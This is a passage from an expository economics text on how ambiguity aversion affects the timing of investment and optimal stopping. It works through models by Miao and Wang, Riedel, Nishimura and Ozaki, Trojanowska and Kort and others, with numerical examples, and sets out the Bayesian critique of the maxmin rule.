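Now suppose that the investor thinks the chance of a rise is either one half or one quarter. After one rise, investing still yields 5, but waiting is worth only

0.2 × ¼ × 80 = 4.

The ambiguity-averse investor therefore invests after the first rise. At the start, the opportunity is worth 0.2 × ¼ × 5 = 0.25, less than a third of its value to the other investor. Both investors still wait at the start, because paying 145 for a project worth 100 would lose 45. (Miao and Wang give the NPV at the start as −21. They get this figure by adding up the project's expected value in all three periods, whereas their other calculations count its value only once, when the investor buys it.)

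Ambiguity hastens investment only if it is large enough to change the decision. After one rise, waiting is worth exactly 5 when the chance of another rise is 0.31. An investor whose lowest probability was 0.4 would value waiting at 6.4 and still wait for the second rise.

The example also depends on extreme impatience. A discount factor of 0.2 corresponds to an interest rate of 400% per period, which is why a sure 5 can compete with an even chance of 80. With a discount factor of 0.9, the investor would take the 5 only if the lowest chance of another rise were below 7%. Propositions 3 and 4 hold for any discount factor between 0 and 1, but they guarantee only that ambiguity never makes the investor wait longer, not that it changes the date of investment in a particular case.

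### How far the threshold falls

To measure the effect, Miao and Wang use ε-contamination in a problem with no final date. The project's value, x, is drawn independently from the same reference distribution in every period, so the continuation payoff does not depend on today's value. At the threshold x*, the investor is indifferent between investing and waiting, so the continuation payoff equals x* − I.

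The value of the opportunity can therefore be written as

V(x) = (x* − I) + max(x − x*, 0).

The investor has x* − I even after a bad draw, because waiting is worth that much, and receives the excess over x* after a good one. Under ε-contamination, the expected value of next period's V has weight 1 − ε on its average under the reference distribution and weight ε on its lowest possible level, which is x* − I. The condition for indifference is

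x* − I = β [ (x* − I) + (1 − ε) E[max(x − x*, 0)] ].

Collecting the terms in x* − I gives Proposition 6(i),

x* − I = [β(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] × E[max(x − x*, 0)].

This is the reservation-wage equation with the cost of investment in place of unemployment benefit. A higher ε reduces the right side, so the threshold falls.

Suppose the project costs 1, β is 0.9, and x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The expected improvement is then (2 − x*)²/4, and the equation becomes a quadratic. The table gives its solutions. The values in the last column hold if the reference distribution is correct.

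| ε | Threshold x* | Value of waiting, x* − I | Average number of draws before investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 0.52 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 |

Moderate ambiguity lowers the investment threshold only slightly. An investor who puts only half their weight on the reference distribution still demands a project worth 40% more than it costs. The threshold falls slowly because a less demanding investor is more likely to see an acceptable project next period, which partly offsets the lost confidence.

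In the January 2004 draft, Miao and Wang describe ambiguity as partly offsetting the effect of risk on the threshold. If the investor knew that x lay between 0.5 and 1.5, the threshold would be 1.26. Widening the range to between 0 and 2 raises the threshold to 1.52. An ε of about 0.79 would bring it back to 1.26.

### Total ignorance and the NPV rule

The last row of the table shows the case ε = 1, which Miao and Wang include in their set-up. The investor gives the reference distribution no weight and considers every distribution over the possible values, including one in which no draw is ever worth more than the project costs. Waiting is worth nothing under that distribution, so its worst-case value is zero. The investor therefore accepts any project worth more than its cost, which is the NPV rule.

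The NPV rule is wrong for McDonald and Siegel's investor because it ignores the value of being able to invest later. Miao and Wang's investor also has this option and knows it, but is too pessimistic to place any value on it. Miao and Wang conclude that the NPV rule, which business textbooks teach, can be optimal for someone with an extremely high degree of ambiguity aversion.

Such an investor would take a project worth 1.05 for a gain of 0.05, although someone who trusted the reference distribution would value waiting at 0.52. If that distribution is correct, a person who waits and then follows the NPV rule can expect 0.41, about a fifth less than under the best plan. The investor with ε = 0.5 loses only about 0.01. In this example, ambiguity aversion therefore reduces the expected payoff only slightly unless it is extreme, at least when the reference distribution is correct.

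### Acting as a way out of ambiguity

The job-search model and Miao and Wang's baseline support the view that acting is the cautious choice, although people often think of delay that way. Acting lets someone take a certain sum instead of betting on a future whose odds they do not know.

Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if the next ball drawn from Ellsberg's Urn I is red, and someone offers you $45 for it. If you knew half the balls were red, you would keep the ticket. If you thought the share of red balls could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and followed the maxmin rule, the ticket would be worth $40 to you and you would sell. An opportunity to invest later is like the ticket, and investing now for a known payoff is like selling it. Greater doubt about the urn lowers the price at which you would sell but doesn't change the value of the $45.

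The conclusion does not depend on ε-contamination or on a particular kind of project. Propositions 3 and 4 require payoffs that are bounded, continuous and increasing in x, and some regularity conditions on the set of priors. For investment, they also require a single threshold above which the investor acts. Job offers and many investment problems fit these conditions. The demanding assumption is that the decision maker knows the payoff from acting. The January draft concludes without qualification that an ambiguity-averse person acts earlier. The October version limits this conclusion to choices that resolve all the uncertainty, because ambiguous returns after investing may reverse the result.

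Miao and Wang use the argument to explain why workers tend to accept low wages in recessions. Risk seems to be higher then, so the standard theory predicts that workers will hold out for higher wages. Miao and Wang suggest that workers in a recession are less sure of their chances of getting a good offer, which lowers the reservation wage. They do not test this explanation. A simpler one is that offers become worse or rarer in a recession, so even workers who know the exact odds settle for less.

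### A general theory of stopping with a set of priors

*Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) provides the mathematics for such problems by extending the classical theory of optimal stopping to decision makers who follow the maxmin rule. The working paper, *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007), illustrates the theory with a driver who is driving along the Rhine and wants to park as close as possible to a landing stage. The driver cannot see whether the places ahead are free and does not know what share of them are.

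The best plan is to act as if the lowest share in the set were the true one. A driver who thinks that as few as one place in a hundred may be free should take the first free place once they are within 68 places of the landing stage. By the same formula, a driver who knows that one place in fifty is free should drive on until they are 34 places away. A driver who thinks the share lies between these two figures therefore starts looking twice as far from the landing stage as one who is sure of the higher figure.

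The usual way to solve a stopping problem is backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last date and then working back to the present. Riedel gives an example in which this fails under the maxmin rule. A price will move up or down twice. Stopping after one move pays 3 if the price rose and 1 if it fell. Stopping after both moves pays 6 if there was one rise and one fall, in either order, and nothing otherwise. The decision maker considers two distributions, one in which the chance of a rise is ⅓ at each move and one in which it is ⅔ at each move.

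Suppose that stopping immediately pays 2.5. Seen from the start, waiting for both moves is worth 2.67 under either distribution, so waiting looks better. But after a rise, the worst case for waiting is a ⅔ chance of another rise, which makes waiting worth 2, less than the 3 from stopping. After a fall, the worst case is a ⅓ chance of a rise, so waiting is again worth 2. Working back to the start, the decision maker values the opportunity to stop later at only 2.33 and takes the 2.5 at once.

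The two methods disagree because the set of priors is not rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding distributions in which the chance of a rise depends on the first move. Waiting for both moves is then worth only 2 in the worst case, and both methods recommend stopping at once. Riedel proves that backward induction always works with rectangular sets, and Miao and Wang's set is rectangular because they specify it one period at a time. In Riedel's example, however, stopping at once is optimal for someone planning from the start only because of the added distributions. A person who is unsure about a single fixed probability may therefore have less reason to hurry than a model with a rectangular set implies.

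Riedel also proves that, with a rectangular set, the maxmin decision maker behaves in any one problem like an expected-value maximiser who believes the worst-case distribution in the set. For the driver, this is the distribution with the lowest share of free places. The worst case may be a different distribution in a problem with different payoffs, so someone who observes the same person in several problems can sometimes tell that no single distribution explains all their choices. The worst case can even change within one problem, as Riedel finds with barrier options, which are financial contracts that begin or end when a price crosses a specified level.

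## The case for using a single probability

In some of the models discussed so far, ambiguity delays investment, and in others it hastens action. These models assume that people follow the maxmin rule, which Bayesians reject. Bayesians accept Savage's conclusion that a rational person acts on one subjective probability for each event, however thin the evidence. A Bayesian who is unsure of the chance of a boom weights each possible value by how likely they think it is, and acts on the average.

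In the factory example, the chance of a boom lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A Bayesian who considers the high values as likely as the low ones averages them to 0.5. Building now is then worth 29.1 and waiting is worth 36.4, the same as when the firm knew the chance was 0.5. For a Bayesian, imprecision about the chance affects timing only if waiting can reduce it, in which case it is a reason to wait.

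### What a trial run is worth

Suppose that a project gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. It succeeds with chance θ, which the investor does not know. They think θ is either 0.1 or 0.9 and give each value a weight of one half. The chance of success is then

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5,

so investing today is worth zero on average. It would also be worth zero if the investor knew that θ was exactly 0.5. Someone who must decide today can ignore the difference between the two cases, because the expected payoff depends only on the average of θ.

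Now let the investor first run a free trial, which succeeds with the same chance θ. If they know that θ is 0.5, the result tells them nothing about the project and the trial is worth nothing. If θ may be 0.1 or 0.9, a successful trial raises the weight on 0.9 from one half to 0.9. The project's chance of success rises to 0.82, and investing is worth 0.64. A failed trial lowers the chance to 0.18, and the investor stays out. The trial succeeds half the time, so it is worth

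½ × 0.64 = 0.32.

When the average of θ is one half, the trial is worth twice the variance of θ. If θ were either 0.4 or 0.6, the trial would be worth only 0.02. Greater imprecision therefore makes a Bayesian more willing to wait for the trial, but it doesn't change how they value investing today.

The trial must also be able to change the decision to have any value. If success paid 10 instead of 1, the investor would go ahead even after a failed trial, because a 0.18 chance of winning 10 outweighs a 0.82 chance of losing 1. The trial would then be worth nothing, even though the imprecision would be as great as before.

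### The same trial under the maxmin rule

An investor who follows the maxmin rule may be unwilling to settle on equal weights. Suppose the weight on 0.9 can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A weight of 0.3 is the worst case both for investing at once and for waiting. At that weight, investing at once has a 0.34 chance of success and an expected loss of 0.32. If the investor waits, the trial has a 0.34 chance of success and investing after a success is worth 0.47, so waiting is worth 0.16.

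| Investor's belief | NPV of investing at once | Value of the opportunity, V | Gain over investing now | Option premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ is 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.5 on θ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weight of 0.7 on θ = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Weight between 0.3 and 0.7, maxmin rule | −0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The Bayesian with equal weights and the maxmin investor both wait, but for different reasons. The Bayesian waits only because of the trial, and without it would be indifferent between investing and staying out. The maxmin investor would refuse to invest today even if no trial were possible. Waiting gives the maxmin investor a gain of 0.48 over investing now, of which 0.32 comes from avoiding the loss they fear from investing today and only 0.16 comes from the trial.

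So the maxmin investor is more reluctant to invest today but values the trial half as much. If the weight on 0.9 could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the trial would be worth nothing to them, because in the worst case even a successful trial would leave the project with no better than an even chance.

A pessimistic Bayesian who put a weight of 0.3 on the high value would arrive at the same figures as the maxmin investor. The two would respond differently to a bet against the project that gains 1 if the project fails and loses 1 if it succeeds. The Bayesian would take the bet, expecting to gain 0.32. The maxmin investor would decline it, because the worst case for this bet is a weight of 0.7, which gives an expected loss of 0.32. The maxmin investor would also decline the opposite bet, much as Ellsberg's respondents avoided both colours in the unknown urn.

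### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that refusing to use a single probability is a mistake, though many theorists regard it as a rational response to poor information. Their critique appeared as *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) and was published as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after having the decision explained. Ellsberg's respondents seemed to pass, since many stood by their bets on reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that they would stand by the choices the same preferences lead them to make when they learn something new between decisions.

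Their examples use an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix, so the chance of red may be anything from 0 to ⅔. A person following the maxmin rule values a $10 bet on black at $3.33 and a $10 bet on red at nothing, so they bet on black. If both bets also pay a $10 bonus when the ball is yellow, the red bet wins on exactly 80 balls and is worth $6.67. The black bet may win on as few as 40 and is still worth $3.33, so the person now prefers red. This switch violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because the bonus is the same for both bets.

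Suppose the person has the bonus and will learn whether the ball is yellow before they choose a colour. At the start they plan to bet on red. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the chance of red is now between 0 and ⅔, and the chance of black is between ⅓ and 1. A bet on red is worth nothing in its worst case and a bet on black is worth $3.33 in its worst case, so the person abandons the plan and bets on black.

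Someone who does not foresee this can lose money whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose they hold a ticket that pays on black or yellow, and they pay a small fee for the right to switch from black to red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. They intend to switch, but when they hear that the ball is not yellow, they stay with black. They have then paid the fee and still hold their original ticket.

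A person who foresees the change of mind would rather not hear the news. Betting on red without the news is worth $6.67. Hearing it would lead them to bet on black and lower the value to $3.33, so they would pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because the usual reason for modelling ambiguity is that people lack information. They write that a statistician who chose not to look at all the data should feel embarrassed.

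The person could instead stick to whatever plan looked best at the start, but then money already spent affects their choices. Suppose the yellow bonus costs $3. Buying it and planning to bet on red is worth $3.67, more than the $3.33 from betting on black without it, so the person buys the bonus and bets on red if the ball is not yellow. If the bonus had cost $4, they would have declined it and bet on black. Once they know that the ball is not yellow, the bonus is worthless and any money spent on it cannot be recovered. They face the same two bets with the same information in both cases, yet they bet on red if they bought the bonus and on black if they did not.

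Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed keeping to the plan by discarding the priors that would lead the person to abandon it. After paying $3 for the bonus, the person would put the chance of red, given that the ball is not yellow, at ⅓ or more. If they had not paid, they would still allow for a chance of zero. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and the facts about the urn are the same in both cases.

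A Bayesian who thinks red and yellow are equally likely has none of these problems. To them, black and red are equally good bets, with or without the bonus and before or after the news.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people avoid the unknown urn because, in ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds. Refusing such a bet is sensible, but carrying the habit over to a laboratory urn that nobody can tamper with is a mistake. The same distinction could apply to investment. A buyer has good reason to be wary when the seller knows more about a factory than they do, but that reason doesn't extend to the weather or the general state of demand, which nobody is rigging against them.

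### Replies to the critique

*Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in a special issue, along with comments from other decision theorists and a rejoinder. Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues (2009), in *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*, say that only some of the people they invited contributed, so the replies are not a survey of the field's views.

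One reply came from Marciano Siniscalchi, who had earlier proposed that ambiguity-averse people foresee their own changes of mind and plan around them. He argues that information and commitment are both valuable, even under ambiguity, and that someone who refuses information is giving it up to gain commitment. In the urn example, a person who could commit to betting on red would not mind hearing whether the ball was yellow. Without that commitment, they pay to avoid the news only because they could change their bet after hearing it.

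The person changes their mind because they lose the protection of the yellow bonus. At the start, the bonus protects the bet on red because fewer red balls would mean more yellow ones. Once the person learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet on red is exposed to all the doubt about the mix. But they could foresee this, and they still end up with the bet they initially judged worse.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment can be rational in other settings. For example, a smoker who throws away cigarettes cannot end the addiction by reasoning, and a player in a game may need to influence an opponent. But they say that an ambiguity-averse person who commits is protecting themselves against their own way of thinking about the urn, which they are free to change.

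Nishimura and Ozaki's firm and Miao and Wang's investor do not have this problem, because their sets of priors are rectangular. They carry out their plans and ignore sunk costs. But making a set rectangular can mean adding probabilities that the person knows are wrong, as the urn shows. If the news is whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set has to let the chance of black run from ⅑ to 1, although the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. A bet on red or yellow is then worth nothing in the worst case instead of $6.67, and the person no longer prefers it.

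Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, accept this kind of enlargement. They interpret the larger set as combining the probabilities the person considers possible with the person's reasoning back from later choices. They regard their model as normative, a guide to how people should decide, even though it can recommend refusing to learn when learning is costly. They consider a plan that a person will later want to abandon a poor recommendation, so they would rather enlarge the set than give up dynamic consistency.

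### Why the evidence may not justify a single prior

The critique shows that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks, but using a single prior may have drawbacks too. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to have a prior. They think rationality requires both coherent choices and beliefs that people can justify, and that these demands sometimes conflict and require a compromise, as moral demands do.

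Suppose that the investor in the trial-run project cannot run a trial and must decide today. A Bayesian who puts a weight of 0.7 on the high value of θ invests and expects to gain 0.32. One who puts a weight of 0.3 on it stays out to avoid an expected loss of the same size. Both satisfy Savage's axioms. If the investor has no evidence for either weight, they must make up a number before the axioms determine whether to invest.

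*Rationality of belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2012) concludes that the Bayesian approach is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief. It is not necessary because people often have too little information to form a prior, and it is not sufficient because it does not explain where a reasonable prior would come from. Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside what he called small worlds, in which a person can consider every relevant contingency in advance. A company deciding whether to build a plant for an untested technology can hardly do that.

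A single probability can be hard to justify even when data are plentiful. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011), a survey of theories for beliefs that no single prior can represent, opens with a couple in their seventies who want to know their risk of heart disease before they buy insurance. They enter their cholesterol and blood pressure into several online calculators and get different answers. A Bayesian would average these answers, but the couple may have no good reason to choose any particular weights.

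Bayesians can reply that a set of priors is no easier to justify than a single prior. Nothing in the trial-run example supports a range of 0.3 to 0.7 over one of 0.1 to 0.9, yet the trial is worth 0.16 to the maxmin investor under the first range and nothing under the second. Gilboa and colleagues give a good reason not to claim more precision than the evidence supports, but that alone does not show that the investor should judge every option by its worst case.

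### When an unknown probability is a reason to delay

If someone argues that a firm should wait because nobody knows the odds, a Bayesian would ask what the firm expects to learn, whether that could change its decision, and whether it is worth the cost of delay. If the firm will learn nothing, the Bayesian does not see the unknown odds alone as a reason to wait. A defender of the maxmin rule would also accept a different reason for waiting, which is that investing now may turn out much worse than waiting under some probability the firm cannot rule out. This reason can hold even if the firm expects to learn nothing.

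The two views lead to different decisions once waiting means giving up some return. Suppose that investing in the trial-run project before any trial earns an extra 0.4. The Bayesian with equal weights compares 0.4 from investing now with 0.32 from waiting, and invests. The maxmin investor compares a worst-case value of 0.08 from investing now with 0.16 from waiting, and waits for the trial.

If there is no such bonus but the trial costs 0.2, the Bayesian pays for it and expects a net gain of 0.12. The maxmin investor would expect to lose 0.04 in the worst case, so they neither run the trial nor invest. Someone who delays because of ambiguity may therefore be less willing to pay for research that could end the delay.

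Finally, suppose that no trial will ever be possible and that investing earns an extra 0.1 whenever it happens. The Bayesian invests at once. The maxmin investor stays out because the worst case is still a loss of 0.22, and will stay out permanently unless something else changes. A Bayesian would say that this investor is rejecting a project with a positive expected return, not waiting. The maxmin investor can answer that the positive return depends on the equal weights, and nobody has given any evidence for those.

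## Which part of the decision is ambiguous

Nishimura and Ozaki argue that ambiguity has opposite effects in their two models because taking a job ends the worker's uncertainty, while building a factory exposes the firm to uncertainty.

A small change to the two-period factory example produces both results. The factory costs 100 and next year earns 180 in a boom or 60 in a slump. Suppose a customer offers to pay the firm a fixed 120 next year in exchange for that year's profit, but only if the firm builds now. If the chance of a boom is one half, the average profit is also 120, so the offer does not change the value of building now. If the chance may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the firm follows the maxmin rule, the offer changes the firm's decision.

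| | Building now | Waiting | Gain over investing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of one half, with or without the customer | 29.1 | 36.4 | 7.3 |
| Chance between 0.3 and 0.7, no customer | 7.3 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| Chance between 0.3 and 0.7, with the customer | 29.1 | 21.8 | −7.3 |

Ambiguity doubles the gain from waiting when the firm doesn't have the customer's contract, but the same ambiguity makes the firm build at once when it does. The contract protects the value of building now, so doubt about the boom reduces only the value of waiting.

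### Ambiguity on both sides of the choice

Miao and Wang turn this into a general model by letting the decision maker be unsure of the termination payoff Ω as well as the continuation payoff. In the simplest version, Ω does not depend on the current state, and the decision maker has a separate set of priors for it. The value of the opportunity becomes

V(x) = max { min E[Ω], π(x) + β min E[V(x′)] },

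where each minimum is over its own set of priors. Ambiguity can now lower both expressions in the braces. The value of the opportunity still falls, but the decision maker acts sooner only if the continuation payoff falls further than the termination payoff. Nothing in the general model determines which falls further, so Miao and Wang have no general result on timing here.

Their Proposition 5 considers ambiguity about the termination payoff Ω alone. It keeps the beliefs about waiting fixed and enlarges the set of priors for Ω. The decision maker then acts later. For example, a firm might put off closing because it is unsure what its assets would sell for.

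Other papers often state the result for a known payoff as if it held for timing decisions in general. Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, call it "conventional wisdom" that ambiguity accelerates timing. Their proof compares the value of the opportunity with a payoff from acting that ambiguity does not change, as Miao and Wang's Propositions 3 and 4 also assume. A companion paper, *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems* (Alvarez and Christensen, 2019), extends the result to any number of random factors, again assuming that the payoff is known on the day of the decision.

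### A project that earns an uncertain profit every period

For a factory, the termination payoff is usually a stream of future profits. Miao and Wang model this by letting x be the profit in the current period instead of the project's full value. A project that earns x now is worth

Ω(x) = x + β min E[Ω(x′)],

and the investor pays I to obtain it. The investor uses the same set of priors before and after investing.

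As in their example with a known payoff, the reference distribution is the same in every period and the set of priors is an ε-contamination of it. Let m be the average profit under the reference distribution and a the lowest possible profit. In the worst case, the investor expects each later profit to be (1 − ε)m + εa, so the project is worth

Ω(x) = x + [β/(1 − β)] × [(1 − ε)m + εa].

At the threshold x*, waiting is worth Ω(x*) − I, and the same steps as for a known payoff give Proposition 6(ii):

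x* + [β/(1 − β)] × [(1 − ε)m + εa] − I = [β(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] × E[max(x − x*, 0)].

The right side is the same as in the equation for a known payoff. The left side now contains ε too, because ambiguity reduces the value of the project the investor is buying.

Suppose profit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, β is 0.9, and the project costs 10. Without ambiguity, later profits are worth 9 on average, so the equation reduces to the one for a known payoff with a cost of 1, and both problems have a threshold of 1.52. The table compares them as ambiguity grows. The average number of draws before investing is calculated assuming the reference distribution is correct.

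| ε | Threshold, known payoff | Average draws | Threshold, profit every period | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 4.2 | 1.52 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.51 | 4.1 | 1.68 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 4.0 | 1.91 | 23.5 |

When ε is 0.1, the investor who receives a known sum invests only slightly sooner, but the investor who receives a stream of profits waits more than five times as long. If ε exceeds one ninth, the second investor never invests, because even with the highest possible profit today, the project would be worth less than 10 in the worst case.

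For an investor who sees a profit of 1.52, the value of investing now falls by 0.90 with ε = 0.1, from 0.52 to −0.38. The value of waiting falls by only 0.50, to just above zero. The value of waiting cannot fall below zero, since an investor who waits can always refuse to buy.

Proposition 6(ii) also states that the threshold rises with ε for any reference distribution. Rearranging the equation shows why:

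x* + [β/(1 − β)] × [(1 − ε)E[min(x, x*)] + εa] = I.

Later profits count here only up to x*, because an investor who waits will invest as soon as profit exceeds x* and so will still collect the higher profits. In the two-period example, the firm likewise collected the boom profit whether it built early or late. More ambiguity shifts weight from the average of these capped profits to a, the lowest possible profit. The left side then falls unless x* rises.

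The investor's ambiguity about waiting can differ from the ambiguity about the project. Suppose that ε is 0.1 for the profits that may appear while the investor waits, but long-term sales contracts make the profits after investing less ambiguous. If ε for those later profits is a little under 0.006, the threshold stays at 1.52, the same as for someone who knows the distribution. If it is any higher, the investor waits longer. This small amount of ambiguity about the project offsets the ambiguity about waiting because it applies to a stream of profits worth 9, while the ambiguity about waiting applies only to an expected improvement worth 0.52. According to the abstract of Miao and Wang's published paper, timing depends on the relative degrees of ambiguity about the two payoffs, but equal degrees can still have very unequal effects.

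At ε = 1, the investor who receives a known sum and the one who receives a stream of profits both follow the NPV rule, but the second assumes that every later profit will equal a. In the example, a is zero, so today's profit alone would have to cover the cost of 10, and this investor never buys.

### A lag before the first revenue

Even a one-time payoff is ambiguous if it arrives after the decision. Delaney models a firm that commits to a project and receives the project's value after a lag of L years. She assumes κ-ignorance about the growth rate of that value and has the firm pay the cost at the end of the lag.

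While the firm waits for delivery, the project's value grows in the worst case at μ − κσ. A project worth W at the time of the decision therefore has a worst-case expected value of We^((μ − κσ)L) at delivery. The firm commits when this figure reaches the threshold it would use without a lag, so the threshold at the time of the decision is

W* × e^((κσ − μ)L).

Ambiguity lowers W*, because it makes waiting less attractive, but it raises the second factor, because the firm expects less growth before delivery. Which effect is larger depends on the lag. The firm in the earlier example has a discount rate of 6%, a reference growth rate of 2%, a volatility of 20% and a cost of 1. If it knows the growth rate, its threshold is 2.37 without a lag, 2.14 with a lag of five years and 1.59 with a lag of twenty. With κ = 0.1, the worst-case growth rate is zero and the threshold is 1.77 whatever the lag.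 Ambiguity therefore hastens the decision if the lag is shorter than about fifteen years and delays it if the lag is longer. With κ = 0.2, the effect reverses at about eleven years. Paying the cost at the start of the lag would raise every threshold but would not change the lags at which the effect reverses.

These figures compare firms that face the same lag. Delaney's main proposition compares a firm that faces both a lag and ambiguity with one that faces neither. This is a stricter test of ambiguity's effect, because a lag alone lowers the threshold when the project is expected to grow. In either comparison a lag can reverse the usual result, but with these growth rates it has to be much longer than most construction takes.

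### Projects with a limited life

Nishimura and Ozaki's main result is for a project that runs forever. Trojanowska and Kort (2010), in *The Worst Case for Real Options*, give the project a life of T years from the day it starts. The firm can still wait as long as it likes before starting it. With κ-ignorance, the profit at which it invests is

π* = W* × δ/(1 − e^(−δT)), where δ = ρ − μ + κσ.

W* is the same as for a permanent project, since it depends only on how the project's value changes while the firm waits. The other factor converts project value into current profit.

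Trojanowska and Kort identify two opposing effects of ambiguity. It lowers W* (the option value effect) and reduces the project's value at any given profit (the present-value effect). A shorter project life weakens the present-value effect but does not change the option value effect.

For the firm with a 6% discount rate, moving from κ = 0 to κ = 0.1 raised the profit threshold of a permanent project. If the project lasts twenty years, the threshold falls from 0.172 to 0.152, because W* still drops by a quarter while the project loses only 15% of its value. The firm invests sooner under ambiguity in any project that lasts less than about 44 years. Many factories and most products don't last that long, so the argument that ambiguity delays investment is less general than the model of a permanent project suggests.

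The direction of the effect can also change as ambiguity grows. Trojanowska and Kort use a discount rate of 20%, a growth rate of 10%, a volatility of 20%, an investment cost of 100 and a project life of fifteen years. The profit threshold is 30.2 without ambiguity. It falls to 27.9 at κ = 0.3 and rises back above 30.2 at about κ = 0.65, where the firm thinks growth could be anything from −3% to 23% a year.

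They also report that ambiguity may raise the chance of investment over a short horizon but lowers it over a long one. However, they calculate this chance under the worst-case growth rate, so it reflects the firm's pessimism about whether profit will ever reach the threshold. The actual growth rate does not depend on what the firm believes, so a lower threshold never makes the firm invest later.

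The assumption that the firm can wait indefinitely to invest in a project with a limited life favours early investment. With a patent that expires on a fixed date, by contrast, each year of waiting also removes a year of profits.

### Ambiguity about the cost

So far the cost of investing has been fixed. In *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest*, Flor and Hesel (2011) let both the project's value and its cost change at random, and the firm is unsure of both growth rates. They let an imaginary opponent choose the growth rates and penalize the opponent for moving away from the reference distribution, rather than taking the worst case in a fixed range. The firm knows the current value and cost when it invests. Ambiguity aversion lowers the ratio of value to cost at which the firm invests.

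A firm that waits may see the project's value grow too slowly or its cost grow too fast. Investing removes both possibilities by fixing the payoff at today's value less today's cost. Alvarez and Christensen prove that slow growth in value combined with fast growth in cost is the worst case under κ-ignorance.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that the project's value has the same reference growth rate of 2% and volatility of 20% as before. Its cost has a reference growth rate of zero and a volatility of 10%, and the two move independently. With a discount rate of 6%, their result implies that a firm that knows both growth rates invests when the project is worth 2.53 times its cost. If κ is 0.1 for the value only, the ratio falls to 1.89. If κ is 0.1 for the cost as well, it falls to 1.78.

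When the cost is fixed, the κ-ignorance model always reduces to the NPV rule under extreme ambiguity. In Flor and Hesel's model, the firm reaches that rule only if the reference growth rate is low enough relative to volatility. Otherwise, its investment threshold stays strictly above the cost, however averse to ambiguity the firm is.

By contrast, if a firm learns the final bill only after construction has started, its cost is part of an ambiguous termination payoff, and Miao and Wang's Proposition 5 suggests that ambiguity delays investment. Suppose the firm knows the growth rate but thinks the average final bill could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. It plans for 1.2, and since the threshold is proportional to the cost, it waits until the project is worth 2.84 instead of 2.37. Whether ambiguity about cost hastens or delays investment therefore depends on whether the firm can fix the price before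 it commits.

### When the market does not supply a discount factor

Ambiguity can also come from how a firm values a project. If investors can trade assets that carry the project's risks, market prices imply one discount factor, which gives the value today of a payoff in each future state. In an incomplete market, some risks are not traded, so many discount factors fit the observed prices. Thijssen (2006) considers the choice of discount factor the most important part of appraising an investment. For incomplete markets, he uses good-deal bounds, which exclude discount factors that would make some investments look implausibly attractive but still leave a range of possible values for the project.

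A firm that uses the lowest value in this range behaves much like one that follows the maxmin rule. For κ-ignorance, Trojanowska and Kort prove that valuing profits at the worst-case growth rate, μ − κσ, gives the same investment decision as using the reference growth rate with a random discount factor of volatility κ. This discount factor is low when profits are unexpectedly high, so the firm gives less weight to good outcomes.

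Missing markets can therefore make a firm invest sooner or later. If the firm can sell the finished project for a known sum, the range of discount factors lowers only the value of waiting, and the firm invests sooner. If it has to keep a permanent project and value the profits itself, it invests later. Tsekrekos and Yannacopoulos study projects whose value can also jump. Firms have little data about jumps because they are rare, and jump risk is hard to trade, so the firm has two separate reasons to consider a set of distributions.

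### Ambiguity about volatility

Nishimura and Ozaki treat the volatility of profit as known, but past volatility may be a poor guide to future volatility. Suppose that the firm knows the growth rate but thinks that volatility may take any value between σ₁ and σ₂, and may change over time. While the firm waits, the value of the opportunity then satisfies

min { ½σ²W²V″ } + μWV′ − ρV = 0,

where the minimum is over volatilities between σ₁ and σ₂. Volatility appears only in the term with V″. The value of the opportunity is a convex function of W, so V″ is positive and the minimum is at σ₁. The worst case is the lowest volatility, since a firm that can refuse a bad project benefits from large swings in its value.

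The finished project is worth π/(ρ − μ), which does not depend on volatility. Ambiguity about volatility therefore reduces the value of waiting without changing the value of investing now, so the firm invests sooner. A firm with a 6% discount rate and a 2% growth rate that knows volatility to be 30% invests when profit reaches 0.126. If it thinks volatility may be anywhere from 20% to 40%, it behaves as if volatility were 20% and invests at 0.095. At a current profit of 0.05, the opportunity to invest is then worth 0.45 to the firm, instead of 0.55.

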